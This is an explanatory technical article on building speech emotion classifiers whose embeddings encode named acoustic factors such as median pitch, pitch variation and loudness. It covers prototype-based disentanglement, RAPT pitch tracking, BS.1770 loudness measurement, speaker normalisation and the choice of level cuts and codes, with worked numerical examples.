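# Building speech classifiers whose embeddings are organised by pitch, loudness and other named acoustic factors

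## What a speech embedding is and what it means to disentangle one

A speech classifier is a program that takes a recording of a person talking and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as the speaker's emotion, the speaker's identity or the word spoken. Nearly all are now neural networks, which give a label without a reason that a person could check. If the label is "angry", the output does not show whether that was due mainly to loudness, pitch or the words.

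One way to get reasons for a classifier's label is to build them into the network. Between the recording and the label, the network computes a short list of numbers called the embedding. Engineers can train the network so that chosen numbers in the embedding represent acoustic factors. These are properties of the voice that have familiar names and that software can measure, such as how high it is, how much its pitch varies, and how loud it is.

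### Encoder, output layer and loss

A classifier has an encoder, which turns the recording into an embedding, and an output layer, which turns the embedding into a label. Almudévar, Mariotte and colleagues (2024) built an emotion classifier of this kind in *Predefined Prototypes for Intra-Class Separation and Disentanglement*. Its encoder receives the sound energy in 128 frequency bands, measured over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, so a three-second recording becomes roughly 38,000 numbers. The encoder turns these into an embedding of 16 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 16-dimensional space.

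The output layer holds one weight for every pairing of a coordinate with a class. For each class, it multiplies every coordinate by its weight and adds up the products. The sum, which can be any real number, is the logit of that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The cross-entropy loss for one recording is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so it is larger when that probability is lower. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights together, in small steps, to lower the average loss.

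Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding has only two coordinates, one that tracks pitch and one that tracks loudness, and that a recording has the embedding (2, 1). The weights for "angry" are 0.5 and 2, so its logit is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. Weights of 1 and 0 give "happy" a logit of 2, and weights of 0 and −1 give "sad" a logit of −1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The loss is 0.33 if the speaker was angry and 4.33 if the speaker was sad, so training will change the network much more in the second case.

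### Why ordinary training mixes the factors

We can call that the plain network. Suppose a mixed network has an encoder that outputs pitch plus loudness as one coordinate and pitch minus loudness as the other. It maps the same recording to (3, 1), and with suitable weights it produces exactly the same logits as the plain network.

| | Value | Added to "angry" | Added to "happy" | Added to "sad" |
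|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network: pitch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain network: loudness | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Mixed network: pitch + loudness | 3 | 3.75 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Mixed network: pitch − loudness | 1 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit, either network | | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The two networks give the same output for every recording, so their loss is the same and training does not favour the plain one. But the plain network's output is easier to explain, because its coordinates show that loudness contributed 2 to "angry" and pitch contributed 1. In the mixed network, one coordinate added 3.75 and the other subtracted 0.75, and neither coordinate corresponds to a named acoustic factor. There are infinitely many mixed networks for each plain one. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes the general point that if a representation can be rotated without changing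 the network's output, a single coordinate could stand for any feature.

Individual coordinates are more likely to carry meaning in some layers than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of layer. In the first, an activation function (a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero) acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with coordinates, although the paper reports that they often don't. In the second, nothing singles the coordinates out.

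Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that a classifier trained with plain cross-entropy can recover the hidden factors behind its data up to a linear transformation, meaning that each coordinate of its embedding is a weighted sum of the factors. The proof assumes that the examples of each class cluster around their own centre, that there are enough well-spread classes, and that no two settings of the factors produce the same input. Real speech will satisfy these conditions loosely at best. The result is still encouraging, because it shows that the factors need not end up hopelessly scrambled. But a linear mixture, like the one in the mixed network, is enough to prevent us from reading a single coordinate as a single factor. In a simulation in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020),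 two networks trained on the same classification task from different random starting weights learned embeddings that matched almost perfectly after a linear transformation, so coordinate 3 of one has no particular relation to coordinate 3 of the other.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows that the loss does not constrain coordinates beyond those the labels require, so they may hold anything. With four emotions, at least 13 directions of a 16-dimensional embedding are free, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities and four logits have three independent differences. The paper also proves that coordinates line up with single factors under stricter conditions: the factors are sparse (mostly near zero), activations cannot be negative, training penalises large activations, and there are exactly as many coordinates as factors. In its simulations, networks slowly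 became aligned only when the factors were sparse and the outputs were non-negative. Nobody knows the number of factors behind a corpus of emotional speech, so the last condition is hard to meet on purpose. Even when it is met, the aligned coordinates are in arbitrary order, and somebody still has to find out which one is pitch.

In *Disentangling Textual and Acoustic Features of Neural Speech Representations*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024) describe pitch, loudness, grammar and word meaning as intertwined in the same dimensions of a speech model's internal vectors. They trained small networks to predict words, emotion and speaker from the same frozen vectors of Wav2Vec2, a widely used speech model, in a version fine-tuned for transcription. The networks transcribed words with a 10.3% error rate, and identified which of four emotions was expressed with 63.5% accuracy and which of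 24 speakers was talking with 99.6% accuracy. Even after fine-tuning for transcription, the model had kept nearly everything about who was talking. The scores show that the same vectors contain information about all three, but not how it is spread across their dimensions.

Newer evidence shows that a factor can have its own direction in a speech embedding or share one with a few related factors. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) looked for the directions along which a speech model's averaged vectors vary most. The strongest direction tracked pitch, gender and jitter (instability of pitch) together, the next tracked intensity and speaking rate, and several later ones each tracked a single property. But each direction is a weighted sum of all the raw coordinates and had to be found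 by analysis after training. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), the same group split the vectors into a part that changes over time and a part that is fixed for the speaker, and found pitch in both.

A network can also perform well even if its internal representations are poorly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same image, some evolved through an open-ended search and others trained conventionally. Their outputs were identical, but their internal organisation was radically different, and much messier in the conventionally trained networks. Because drawing one picture is a toy task and the study did not measure speech models, the result shows only what can happen.

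### What disentangled means

Factors of variation are the underlying properties that make one input differ from another. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) use "factors" only for properties that are relevant to the task and call the rest "nuisances". For an emotion classifier, pitch and loudness are factors, and microphone hiss is a nuisance. An embedding is disentangled when each factor has its own coordinates and those coordinates encode nothing else. The plain network above has a disentangled embedding, but the mixed network does not.

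That definition serves as an intuition, but Almudévar and Ortega point out that the field has never agreed on a precise one. One common version requires that a change in one coordinate correspond to a change in one factor. Another requires that a change in one factor move only one coordinate. If two coordinates both hold only pitch, the embedding meets the first requirement but fails the second. If a single coordinate holds both pitch and loudness, the embedding fails the first but meets the second.

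A deeper difficulty, which matters a lot for voices, is that the factors depend on one another. In Almudévar and Ortega's example, a banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow, so you can infer something about its colour from a coordinate that records only shape. Similarly, people who raise their voices tend to raise their pitch, so you could still guess at pitch from a perfectly clean loudness coordinate. A test that counts every such correlation as a failure will reject good embeddings, which is why Almudévar and Ortega propose formal measures that allow for dependence.

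### Why somebody has to supply the factors

A network cannot, in general, discover the factors from unlabelled data alone, as researchers had hoped for some years. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If two independent factors have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the cloud looking the same, but each new axis is a blend of both factors. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to re-describe such factors so that every new coordinate depends on every old one while the distribution of the data stays the same. An algorithm given only the data cannot identify the true description, and an embedding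 that is disentangled with respect to one description is entangled with respect to the others.

Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out disentangling real data, which may have structure that the right built-in assumptions could exploit. To test whether existing methods managed this in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (how strongly training favours independent coordinates) together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Picking good runs without labels did not work. Settings that had done well on one data set beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, when judged by the same score.

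None of those data sets contained speech, and none of the models were classifiers. An emotion label is a form of supervision, so the theorem does not strictly cover a network trained on emotion labels. If Reizinger and colleagues are right, the label can reduce the possible confusions from arbitrary scrambling to linear mixing. But it cannot identify which mixture is pitch, because that requires information about pitch during training.

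Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state what supervision or assumptions a method relies on. In speech, supervision for factors such as loudness and pitch is easy to get, because software can compute them from the waveform and nobody has to rate thousands of recordings by ear. Each recording then has an emotion label and a set of measured factors, and the remaining problem is how to get those measurements into the embedding.

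### Prototypes, from class averages to fixed points

Almudévar and colleagues disentangle embeddings with prototypes. A prototype is a point in embedding space around which the embeddings of some group of recordings should gather. Prototypes were in use before they were applied to acoustic factors, and how their positions are chosen has changed over the years.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, recognise new classes from a handful of examples. They average the embeddings of each class's examples to get its prototype, then compute a new item's class probabilities by applying softmax to the negative squared distances between its embedding and the prototypes. For an embedding h and a prototype c, the negative squared distance expands to −|h|² + 2c·h − |c|². The term −|h|² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, leaving a linear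 output layer with weights 2c and bias −|c|², as in an ordinary classifier.

A class average moves whenever the encoder changes. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead trained the prototypes directly, as 15 vectors in a 40-dimensional embedding space for handwritten digits. Extra loss terms kept each prototype close to a training example, so that a decoder could turn it into a picture. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity. *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) also trains prototypes jointly with the encoder, using several for each class. In both designs, a person can inspect the prototypes after training but does not choose them.

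In *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019) spread one prototype per class as evenly as they could over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, then kept the prototypes fixed and trained only the encoder. On a set of 200 image classes with 200 output dimensions, accuracy was 44.7%, against 33.1% when each class had its own axis. *A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry* (2024) later used error-correcting codes to guarantee the spacing. Both methods were designed to keep the prototypes apart, and the individual coordinates of a prototype have no meaning of their own.

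Almudévar and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no one had explored imposing conditions on prototypes before training. That claim is too broad, since Mettes and colleagues had done so five years earlier. What the prototypes encode is new. In the emotion classifier, a recording's prototype depends on its measured pitch and loudness, not its emotion. An angry and a happy recording with the same measurements therefore share a prototype, while a loud angry recording and a quiet angry one have different prototypes. Training uses the emotion label separately, in the cross-entropy loss.

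### Building meaning in or looking for it afterwards

Fixed prototypes and concept bottleneck models both give coordinates their meaning during training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named properties, then predicts the label from them. Another approach is to train the network in the usual way and interpret it afterwards with probes or attribution. Probes are small models trained to predict a property from frozen embeddings. Attribution methods divide one prediction among the parts of the input or the embedding.

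Li and colleagues distrust searching an embedding for meaning after training. They argue that it is easy to produce several convincing explanations of one prediction that contradict each other, none of them the real one. However, a search works on models that somebody else has trained, and the pitch direction that Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found suggests that there is often meaning to find. Building the meaning in requires controlling the training and deciding beforehand which properties of the voice should get a coordinate.

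## Choosing and measuring the acoustic factors

An acoustic factor should be relevant to the label, or its coordinates will add nothing to the prediction. Software should be able to measure it, and the people who read the explanations should know what it means. Sarcasm, for example, is relevant to emotion, but no standard formula computes it from a waveform. The Hammarberg index, which compares the strongest low-frequency peak in the spectrum with the strongest high-frequency one, is easy to compute, but most people don't know what it means.

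Almudévar and colleagues chose median pitch, the standard deviation of pitch, and loudness for their emotion classifier. They cited earlier phonetic studies that link all three to emotion. Their recordings come from IEMOCAP, an English corpus of acted conversations, and are labelled neutral, happy, angry or sad.

### How pitch and loudness vary with emotion

Anger is the clearest example of an emotion that affects pitch and loudness. *The Contribution of Sound Intensity in Vocal Emotion Perception* reports that angry speech has a higher average pitch, more pitch variation and greater intensity than unemotional speech. *Self-Disclosure Here and Now* describes more pitch variation in anger than in sadness. In *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking*, the average amplitude of angry speech was 2.7 times that of happy speech, while happy and neutral speech did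 not differ significantly.

Average pitch and intensity rise in both happiness and anger, according to *The role of the age and gender, and the complexity of the*. In *AlbEmo*, a set of Albanian recordings, happiness and fear had the highest pitch, anger and happiness were loudest, and sadness was lowest in pitch and softest. *Acoustic-prosodic measures discriminate the emotions of Brazilian portuguese speakers* likewise reports high pitch for joy and surprise, and low pitch for sadness and neutral speech. Median pitch and loudness should therefore separate excited speech from subdued speech more easily than they separate anger from happiness.

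The evidence on sadness is less consistent. In *Beyond semantics*, speakers reciting poetry lowered their pitch to express sorrow. But *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification on vocal emotion* compared each speaker's pitch with that speaker's neutral sentences and found that sad sentences averaged 3.99 standard deviations higher. Angry sentences averaged 5.00 higher and happy ones 7.18, but pitch varied so much within each emotion that the three overlap heavily.

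Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, fitted statistical models to more than 3,000 minutes of emotional speech. The relation between acoustics and emotion was fairly consistent within a corpus but varied between corpora, and differences between individuals, cultures and sexes improved prediction more than any pattern common to everyone. Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, reviewed nearly three decades of research and concluded that how acoustics map to emotion is still unclear. Pitch and loudness are reasonable candidates for an emotion classifier, but published averages can't replace checking them on the corpus being used.

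### Measuring pitch

The measurable counterpart of pitch is the fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close. The folds vibrate in voiced sounds such as vowels and "m", but not in unvoiced sounds such as "s". This vibration makes the waveform repeat. Almudévar and colleagues measured the fundamental frequency with RAPT, a pitch tracker that David Talkin published in 1995. Source code by Derek Lin, which Talkin revised, shows how RAPT works.

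Every 10 milliseconds, the program correlates a 7.5-millisecond stretch of the waveform with stretches that start progressively later. The correlation peaks when the lag between the two stretches equals one period of the voice. At 16,000 samples per second, a 200 Hz voice repeats every 80 samples, so the correlation peaks at a lag of 80 samples. By default, the program looks for peaks between 50 and 550 Hz and keeps up to 19 of them as candidates, along with one candidate for "unvoiced".

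A waveform that repeats every 80 samples also repeats every 160, so there is a similar peak at lag 160, which corresponds to 100 Hz. To favour the shorter lag, the program gives each voiced candidate this cost:

cost = 1 − peak height × (1 − 0.3 × lag ÷ longest lag)

The longest lag here is 320 samples, for 50 Hz. If both peaks have a height of 0.95, the penalty is 0.12 for 200 Hz and 0.19 for 100 Hz. The unvoiced candidate's penalty equals the highest correlation, here 0.95, so it is low only where the waveform barely repeats.

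The program then finds the path through the whole recording with the lowest total penalty, rather than picking the lowest-penalty candidate in each frame separately. A change of pitch between frames adds a penalty that grows with the size of the change. An octave jump would add 1.39 under the general rule, but the program adds only 0.70, which makes it easier to follow a sudden break in the voice. Switching between voiced and unvoiced also adds a penalty, which is smaller where the energy or the spectrum changes in a way that fits the switch. The program outputs the sampling rate divided by the lag for each voiced frame on the chosen path, and zero for each unvoiced frame.

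The median and standard deviation of pitch should include only voiced frames, because those zeros are not pitch measurements. If a recording has 60 voiced frames, all at 200 Hz, and 40 unvoiced frames set to zero, the standard deviation is 0 Hz over the voiced frames but 98 Hz over all 100.

Octave errors are harder to remove. In creaky voice, the low crackle at the end of many English sentences, the vocal folds can produce what *Pitch Synchronisation for Frequency Domain Analysis* (1992) calls quasi-regular subharmonic vibrations. If alternate pulses differ, the waveform repeats closely only every second pulse. Suppose the peak at lag 80 falls to 0.6 while the one at lag 160 stays at 0.95. Then 100 Hz scores better than 200 Hz by 0.25 per frame, and three frames are enough to outweigh the penalty for the jump. The opposite error can occur when the lowest resonance of the vocal tract coincides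 with twice the fundamental frequency, because that harmonic may then dominate the waveform.

If the tracker halves the pitch in six of the example's 60 voiced frames, the median is still 200 Hz, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 30 Hz. The standard deviation is therefore much more sensitive to these errors than the median. Narrowing the pitch search range helps, as does replacing the standard deviation with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), which stays at 0 here. Another option is to drop frames with strong signs of period doubling.

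The unit also matters for pitch variation. Listeners hear a rise from 100 to 120 Hz and a rise from 200 to 240 Hz as the same musical interval, although the second is twice as large in hertz. Both are 3.2 semitones, calculated as 12 × log₂ of the ratio of the two frequencies. A standard deviation in hertz tends to be larger for higher voices, so it partly measures median pitch a second time. Converting to semitones removes this effect. The conversion makes practically no difference to which recordings count as low, medium or high in median pitch, because it preserves their order.

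### Measuring loudness

For loudness, Almudévar and colleagues followed Recommendation BS.1770, a broadcasting standard of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The edition now in force, *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), specifies two filters that first weight the audio by frequency. One imitates the acoustic effect of the listener's head, and the other reduces the lowest frequencies. The published filter coefficients are for audio at 48,000 samples per second, so a program that applies them unchanged to speech at 16,000 samples per second will weight the wrong frequencies.

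The next step is to divide the filtered sound into 400-millisecond blocks, starting a new one every 100 milliseconds, and average the squared sample values in each. For a single microphone, the loudness of a block is −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀ of that average. The unit is LKFS, a decibel scale relative to the full scale of the digital signal, so values for speech are negative. A three-second recording has 27 blocks, but one shorter than 400 milliseconds has none and needs a different measure.

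Gating then removes pauses. The program drops every block below −70 LKFS, computes the combined loudness of the rest, and drops all blocks more than 10 LKFS below that. Suppose half of a recording's blocks are speech at −20 LKFS and half are pauses with background noise at −45. Their combined loudness is about −23, so the second threshold is −33. Only the speech passes, and the recording's measured loudness is −20.

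In ITU's listening tests with single-channel broadcast material, an earlier version of the measure correlated at 0.98 with listeners' judgements of loudness. That supports using the formula to measure how loud a recording sounds when played back, but not how loudly the person was speaking. Raising the recording gain by 6 dB adds 6 LKFS. Halving the speaker's distance from the microphone in open space has about the same effect, so a murmur close to the microphone can measure louder than a shout from across the room.

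Subtracting the speaker's average loudness within one session removes a fixed gain, but not the change in level when the speaker leans towards the microphone. Automatic gain control, which many phones apply, is a worse problem because it shrinks the differences the factor is meant to capture. When recording levels are unreliable, a factor such as the alpha ratio may work better. It compares energy in a low and a high frequency band, so a change in overall gain cancels out.

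### Differences between speakers

Almudévar and colleagues used only female voices, to minimise differences in pitch between speakers. This removes the large average difference in pitch between men and women, but pitch also varies among women.

| | Neutral median pitch | Angry median pitch | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 180 Hz | 215 Hz | 3.1 semitones |
| Speaker B | 230 Hz | 275 Hz | 3.1 semitones |

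If "medium" pitch means 200 to 240 Hz for the whole corpus, speaker A's angry recording and speaker B's neutral one are both medium. Speaker normalisation subtracts each speaker's typical pitch, which puts both neutral recordings at 0 semitones and both angry ones at 3.1. Normalisation makes the factor more informative about emotion, but changes its meaning from "high-pitched" to "high-pitched for this speaker".

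Restricting the data to women leaves the classifier's performance on men unknown. Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026), in *Acoustic Cue Alignment in Audio Language Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, kept both the men and the women in IEMOCAP and used separate pitch cut-offs for each sex. This method doesn't require a baseline for each speaker, but it does not reduce the pitch difference between speakers A and B.

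Full speaker normalisation requires several recordings of each person, preferably including neutral ones. If a speaker appears only in angry recordings, the baseline reflects angry speech and the rise in pitch disappears. The encoder also receives only one recording at a time, so it has to infer from other cues whether 215 Hz is high for this speaker. The named coordinates may therefore be inaccurate even when every measurement is correct, unless the encoder also receives the speaker's baseline as an input. Speaker normalisation suits a service that has several recordings of each caller. For recordings of strangers, cut-offs by sex or for the whole corpus are safer.

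### Keeping the level in the encoder's input

Subtracting each recording's mean from the encoder's input, a common preprocessing step, can make the loudness target impossible to learn. The input usually consists of logarithms of energies, so raising the gain by 10 dB adds the same constant to every value, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. Two copies of a recording at −30 and −20 LKFS could be labelled as low and high loudness, but the encoder would receive identical inputs and produce identical embeddings.

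Some indirect information about loudness would remain for real speech, because a raised voice has a different balance of frequencies from a quiet one. Coordinates trained on such inputs would reflect vocal effort more than loudness. Almudévar and colleagues scaled their inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but do not say whether they scaled each recording separately or used one pair of values for the entire corpus. Using one pair of values preserves differences in level. An easy test is to double the amplitude of a recording and check that the encoder's input changes. Adjusting every audio file to the same peak or average level causes the same loss of information if loudness is measured from the original file.

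### Larger sets of factors

Three factors cover only part of what a voice conveys. The Geneva minimalistic acoustic parameter set (GeMAPS) defines 18 descriptors that have proved useful in research on voice and emotion, including formants (the resonances of the vocal tract), jitter and the ratio of harmonic sound to noise. It summarises these descriptors for each recording in 62 statistics. The program openSMILE extracts both GeMAPS and its extended version, eGeMAPS.

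Sixty-two named statistics are too many for a readable explanation. Tsangko and colleagues condensed eGeMAPS into six concepts: energy, pitch, brightness, dynamics, formants and voice quality. Giving these to an audio language model as written labels alongside the recording raised its average recall over the four IEMOCAP emotions from 75.4% to 77.6%. Deliberately contradictory labels gave 75.8%, so most of the small gain came from the content of the labels.

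A set of factors that works well for one task may not suit another. Kuhlmann, Meise and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Speaker Embedding Disentanglement on Natural Read Speech*, ranked the GeMAPS statistics by how well they distinguished 1,100 speakers. Average pitch came first, followed by the harmonic-to-noise ratio, and the rest of the top ten described formants and the balance of the spectrum. Loudness, which is useful for detecting anger, was not in the top ten. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the model behind it can split weight between correlated statistics or shift it from one to another.

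*Voice Timbre Attribute Detection with Compact and Interpretable Training-Free Acoustic Parameters* (Chiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 13 measures and the relative variation of each over time. One of the 13 is the subharmonic-to-harmonic ratio, which can reveal the period doubling that misleads pitch trackers. A small network with about 11,000 parameters used these 26 numbers to judge which of two voices was, for instance, brighter or hoarser, and was 82.9% accurate. The best competing system reached 83.1%, but it used the internal vectors of a large speech model and a classifier with 10.7 million parameters. A short list of named measures can evidently contain most of the information relevant to a suitable task.

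The result was weaker for speaker identity. Huckvale's *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space* described 10,000 speakers by nine properties, including median pitch and its interquartile range in semitones, breathiness, vocal tract length and loudness. He reduced a speaker-recognition network's embeddings to six dimensions and predicted each from these properties plus age and gender. The correlation was 0.94 for the best-explained dimension and 0.21 for the worst. The network has the same basic design, ECAPA-TDNN, as the encoder of Almudévar and colleagues, so even with a longer list of factors, their free coordinates would probably still hold information that the named factors miss.

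### Tabulating factors and labels before training

Some correlation between the factors is unavoidable. Speaking louder tends to raise pitch, and anger and happiness raise both. Kuhlmann and colleagues describe their factors as highly correlated, and found pitch and formants concentrated in a single dimension of one of their networks. Correlation complicates disentanglement scores and leaves few training examples from which a network can learn to tell the factors apart.

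A factor is useful because it correlates with the label, but too strong a correlation is a problem. If every angry recording were loud and no other recording were, the encoder could match the targets for the loudness coordinates by recognising anger from any cue, including the words, and the embedding would not have to represent loudness itself.

A table of factor levels by label shows how close a corpus comes to this. Here is one for loudness, with invented counts for 300 recordings.

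| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| Happy | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Neutral | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Sad | 45 | 25 | 5 |

Guessing the most common emotion at each level gives 45 + 30 + 55 = 130 correct answers, or 43%, compared with 25% by chance. Loudness therefore helps to predict emotion but is far from enough on its own. The cells for quiet anger and loud sadness have only five recordings each, so the classifier will have few examples of either to learn from. Almudévar and colleagues plotted the same kind of table for all three factors in their training data. Angry recordings were very often loud, and sad ones seldom had medium median pitch.

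The factors should also be cross-tabulated to find rare combinations. Three factors with three levels each have 27 combinations, so 300 recordings would give about 11 to each if the factors were independent. If hardly any recordings combine low pitch with high loudness, the corpus can't be used to test whether the classifier handles them correctly. Repeating the count within each emotion shows whether pitch and loudness still rise together there. A table of levels by speaker and by recording session can expose a faulty measurement. If nearly all of one session's recordings are "loud", the likely cause is the microphone.

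## Turning measurements into levels and codes

A measured factor is a number in its own unit, such as 175 Hz or −17 LKFS. To train an embedding on it, engineers have to turn it into target values for particular coordinates. Almudévar and colleagues sort each measurement into one of three levels (low, medium or high), then write the level as a short row of zeros and ones. Their method would also accept continuous values, but they chose levels because these are easier to interpret.

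### From three measurements to sixteen numbers

The cuts between levels are the 1/3 and 2/3 quantiles of the training set, the values that a third and two thirds of the training recordings fall below. Each level then gets a one-hot code, with a 1 in that level's position and 0s elsewhere. Here is the calculation for one recording, with invented cuts and measurements.

| Factor | Lower cut | Upper cut | Measured | Level | Code |
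|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pitch | 187 Hz | 222 Hz | 175 Hz | Low | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pitch variation | 2.1 semitones | 3.4 semitones | 2.8 semitones | Medium | 0, 1, 0 |
| Loudness | −26 LKFS | −20 LKFS | −17 LKFS | High | 0, 0, 1 |

Joining the three codes gives targets for nine coordinates, which we can call the named coordinates. The embedding has 16 coordinates, so seven zeros complete the prototype:

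(1,0,0, 0,1,0, 0,0,1, 0,0,0,0,0,0,0)

The last seven are the free coordinates. Their target is zero, but training can move them away from zero if that helps predict the emotion.

Each of the 27 combinations of levels has its own prototype. If two recordings differ in the level of one factor, their prototypes differ by 1 in two coordinates, so the squared distance between them is 2. If they differ in all three factors, the squared distance is 6.

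### Where to put the cuts

The cuts can be placed at quantiles or spaced evenly on a linear or logarithmic scale. Suppose a training set has nine recordings with median pitches of 160, 170, 180, 190, 200, 215, 235, 280 and 400 Hz. Equal-width cuts divide the range from 160 to 400 Hz into three bands of 80 Hz. Logarithmic cuts divide it into three equal musical intervals, with each boundary 1.36 times the one before.

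| Method | Cuts | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 187 and 222 Hz | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal-width | 240 and 320 Hz | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 217 and 295 Hz | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Quantile cuts give the network the same number of examples of each level. They are also less sensitive to extreme values. If the 400 Hz measurement is an octave error and the true value is 200 Hz, correcting it moves the equal-width cuts to 200 and 240 Hz. The lower quantile cut stays where it is, and the upper one moves from 222 to 205 Hz.

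The disadvantage of quantile cuts is that the levels only have meaning relative to the corpus. "High" loudness means the loudest third of the training recordings, even if everyone in them was whispering. Cuts at fixed physical values avoid this, and make sense when the values have conventional units. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the pitch of music into 66 logarithmic bins that match the notes of the Western scale, and used 20 equal-width bins each for loudness and timbre. *Language-specific Tonal Features Drive Speaker-Listener Neural Synchronization* (2025) divides the logarithm of pitch into ten equal-width bins. Loudness in LKFS is already logarithmic, so equal-width bins are the natural fixed choice for it.

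Quantile levels can hold unequal shares of the data. *Beyond Silent Letters* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) described the voice to a language model in words such as "high pitch". Its three levels had cuts at the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, so half of the values counted as medium. With five levels, only the lowest and highest tenths counted as "very low" and "very high". We rarely call a third of all voices loud, so these unequal levels are closer to how people use the words.

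### What is lost

Suppose two recordings measure −20.1 and −19.9 LKFS. Hardly anyone could hear the difference, but with a cut at −20 the first is medium and the second is high, and their loudness codes are as different as any two can be. A recording at −12 LKFS, far louder than both, has the same code as the one at −19.9.

The total loss can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three equally common levels hold log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the most that three levels can hold. Wu and colleagues' 25–50–25 division holds 1.5 bits. By comparison, loudness spread evenly over 30 LKFS and measured to the nearest unit would hold log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits.

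The loss matters to the extent that the discarded detail is relevant to the label. Distinguishing four equally common emotions takes 2 bits, and three independent factors with three levels each can hold 4.75 bits. The code therefore has enough capacity, but the cuts between levels may not preserve the distinctions needed to tell the emotions apart.

Wu and colleagues tested this on IEMOCAP with six emotions. They trained three standard kinds of classifier on five measurements: average pitch, average volume, the variation in each, and speaking rate. They scored the classifiers by weighted F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and averages over the emotions, weighting each by how common it is.

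| Form of the measurements | Average weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.320 |
| 3 levels | 0.310 |
| 4 levels | 0.297 |
| 5 levels | 0.313 |
| 6 levels | 0.300 |
| Random guessing | 0.167 |

Sorting the measurements into levels lowered emotion-prediction scores by 0.007 to 0.023. The original measurements did not predict emotion very well either, so the scores had little room to fall. Using four or six levels did slightly worse, perhaps because both put a cut at the median, where recordings are most concentrated and so more of them fall near the boundary. But the differences are small enough to be noise.

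The 1.58-bit limit applies to the target, not the encoder's output. A coordinate whose target is 0 or 1 can take any value in between, so it can still contain finer detail about loudness or something unrelated.

### Distances between codes

One-hot codes discard the order of the levels. An ordinal code keeps that order by using one coordinate for each cut, set to 1 if the measurement is above that cut and 0 otherwise. Low is then 00, medium 10 and high 11. A third option is to use the measurement itself as a single coordinate, rescaled so that a typical low value is 0 and a typical high value is 1.

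| Code | Low | Medium | High | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,0,0 | 0,1,0 | 0,0,1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinal | 0,0 | 1,0 | 1,1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single coordinate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last three columns are squared distances, which matter because training penalises the squared distance between an embedding and its prototype. If a recording is loud, the one-hot penalty is 2 whether the encoder produces the code for "low" or "medium". With the ordinal code, the penalty is 2 for "low" and 1 for "medium", which better reflects the size of the mistake.

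The codes also differ in how they represent uncertainty about the level. The output that minimises the average squared distance is the average of the possible codes, weighted by their probabilities. If low and high are equally likely, that average is (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the one-hot code and (0.5, 0.5) for the ordinal one. Neither can be confused with medium. On the single coordinate the average is 0.5, which is also the target for medium, so a reader cannot distinguish a moderate voice from one that is equally likely to be low or high.

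An ordinal code for three levels needs only two coordinates. It is also called a thermometer code because the ones fill up from one end. Some implementations add a coordinate that never changes. *CRISP* (2026), which compares ways to turn numbers into bits for a rule-based classifier, notes that the top bit of its thermometer code is always 0, so only n − 1 of its n bits are useful.

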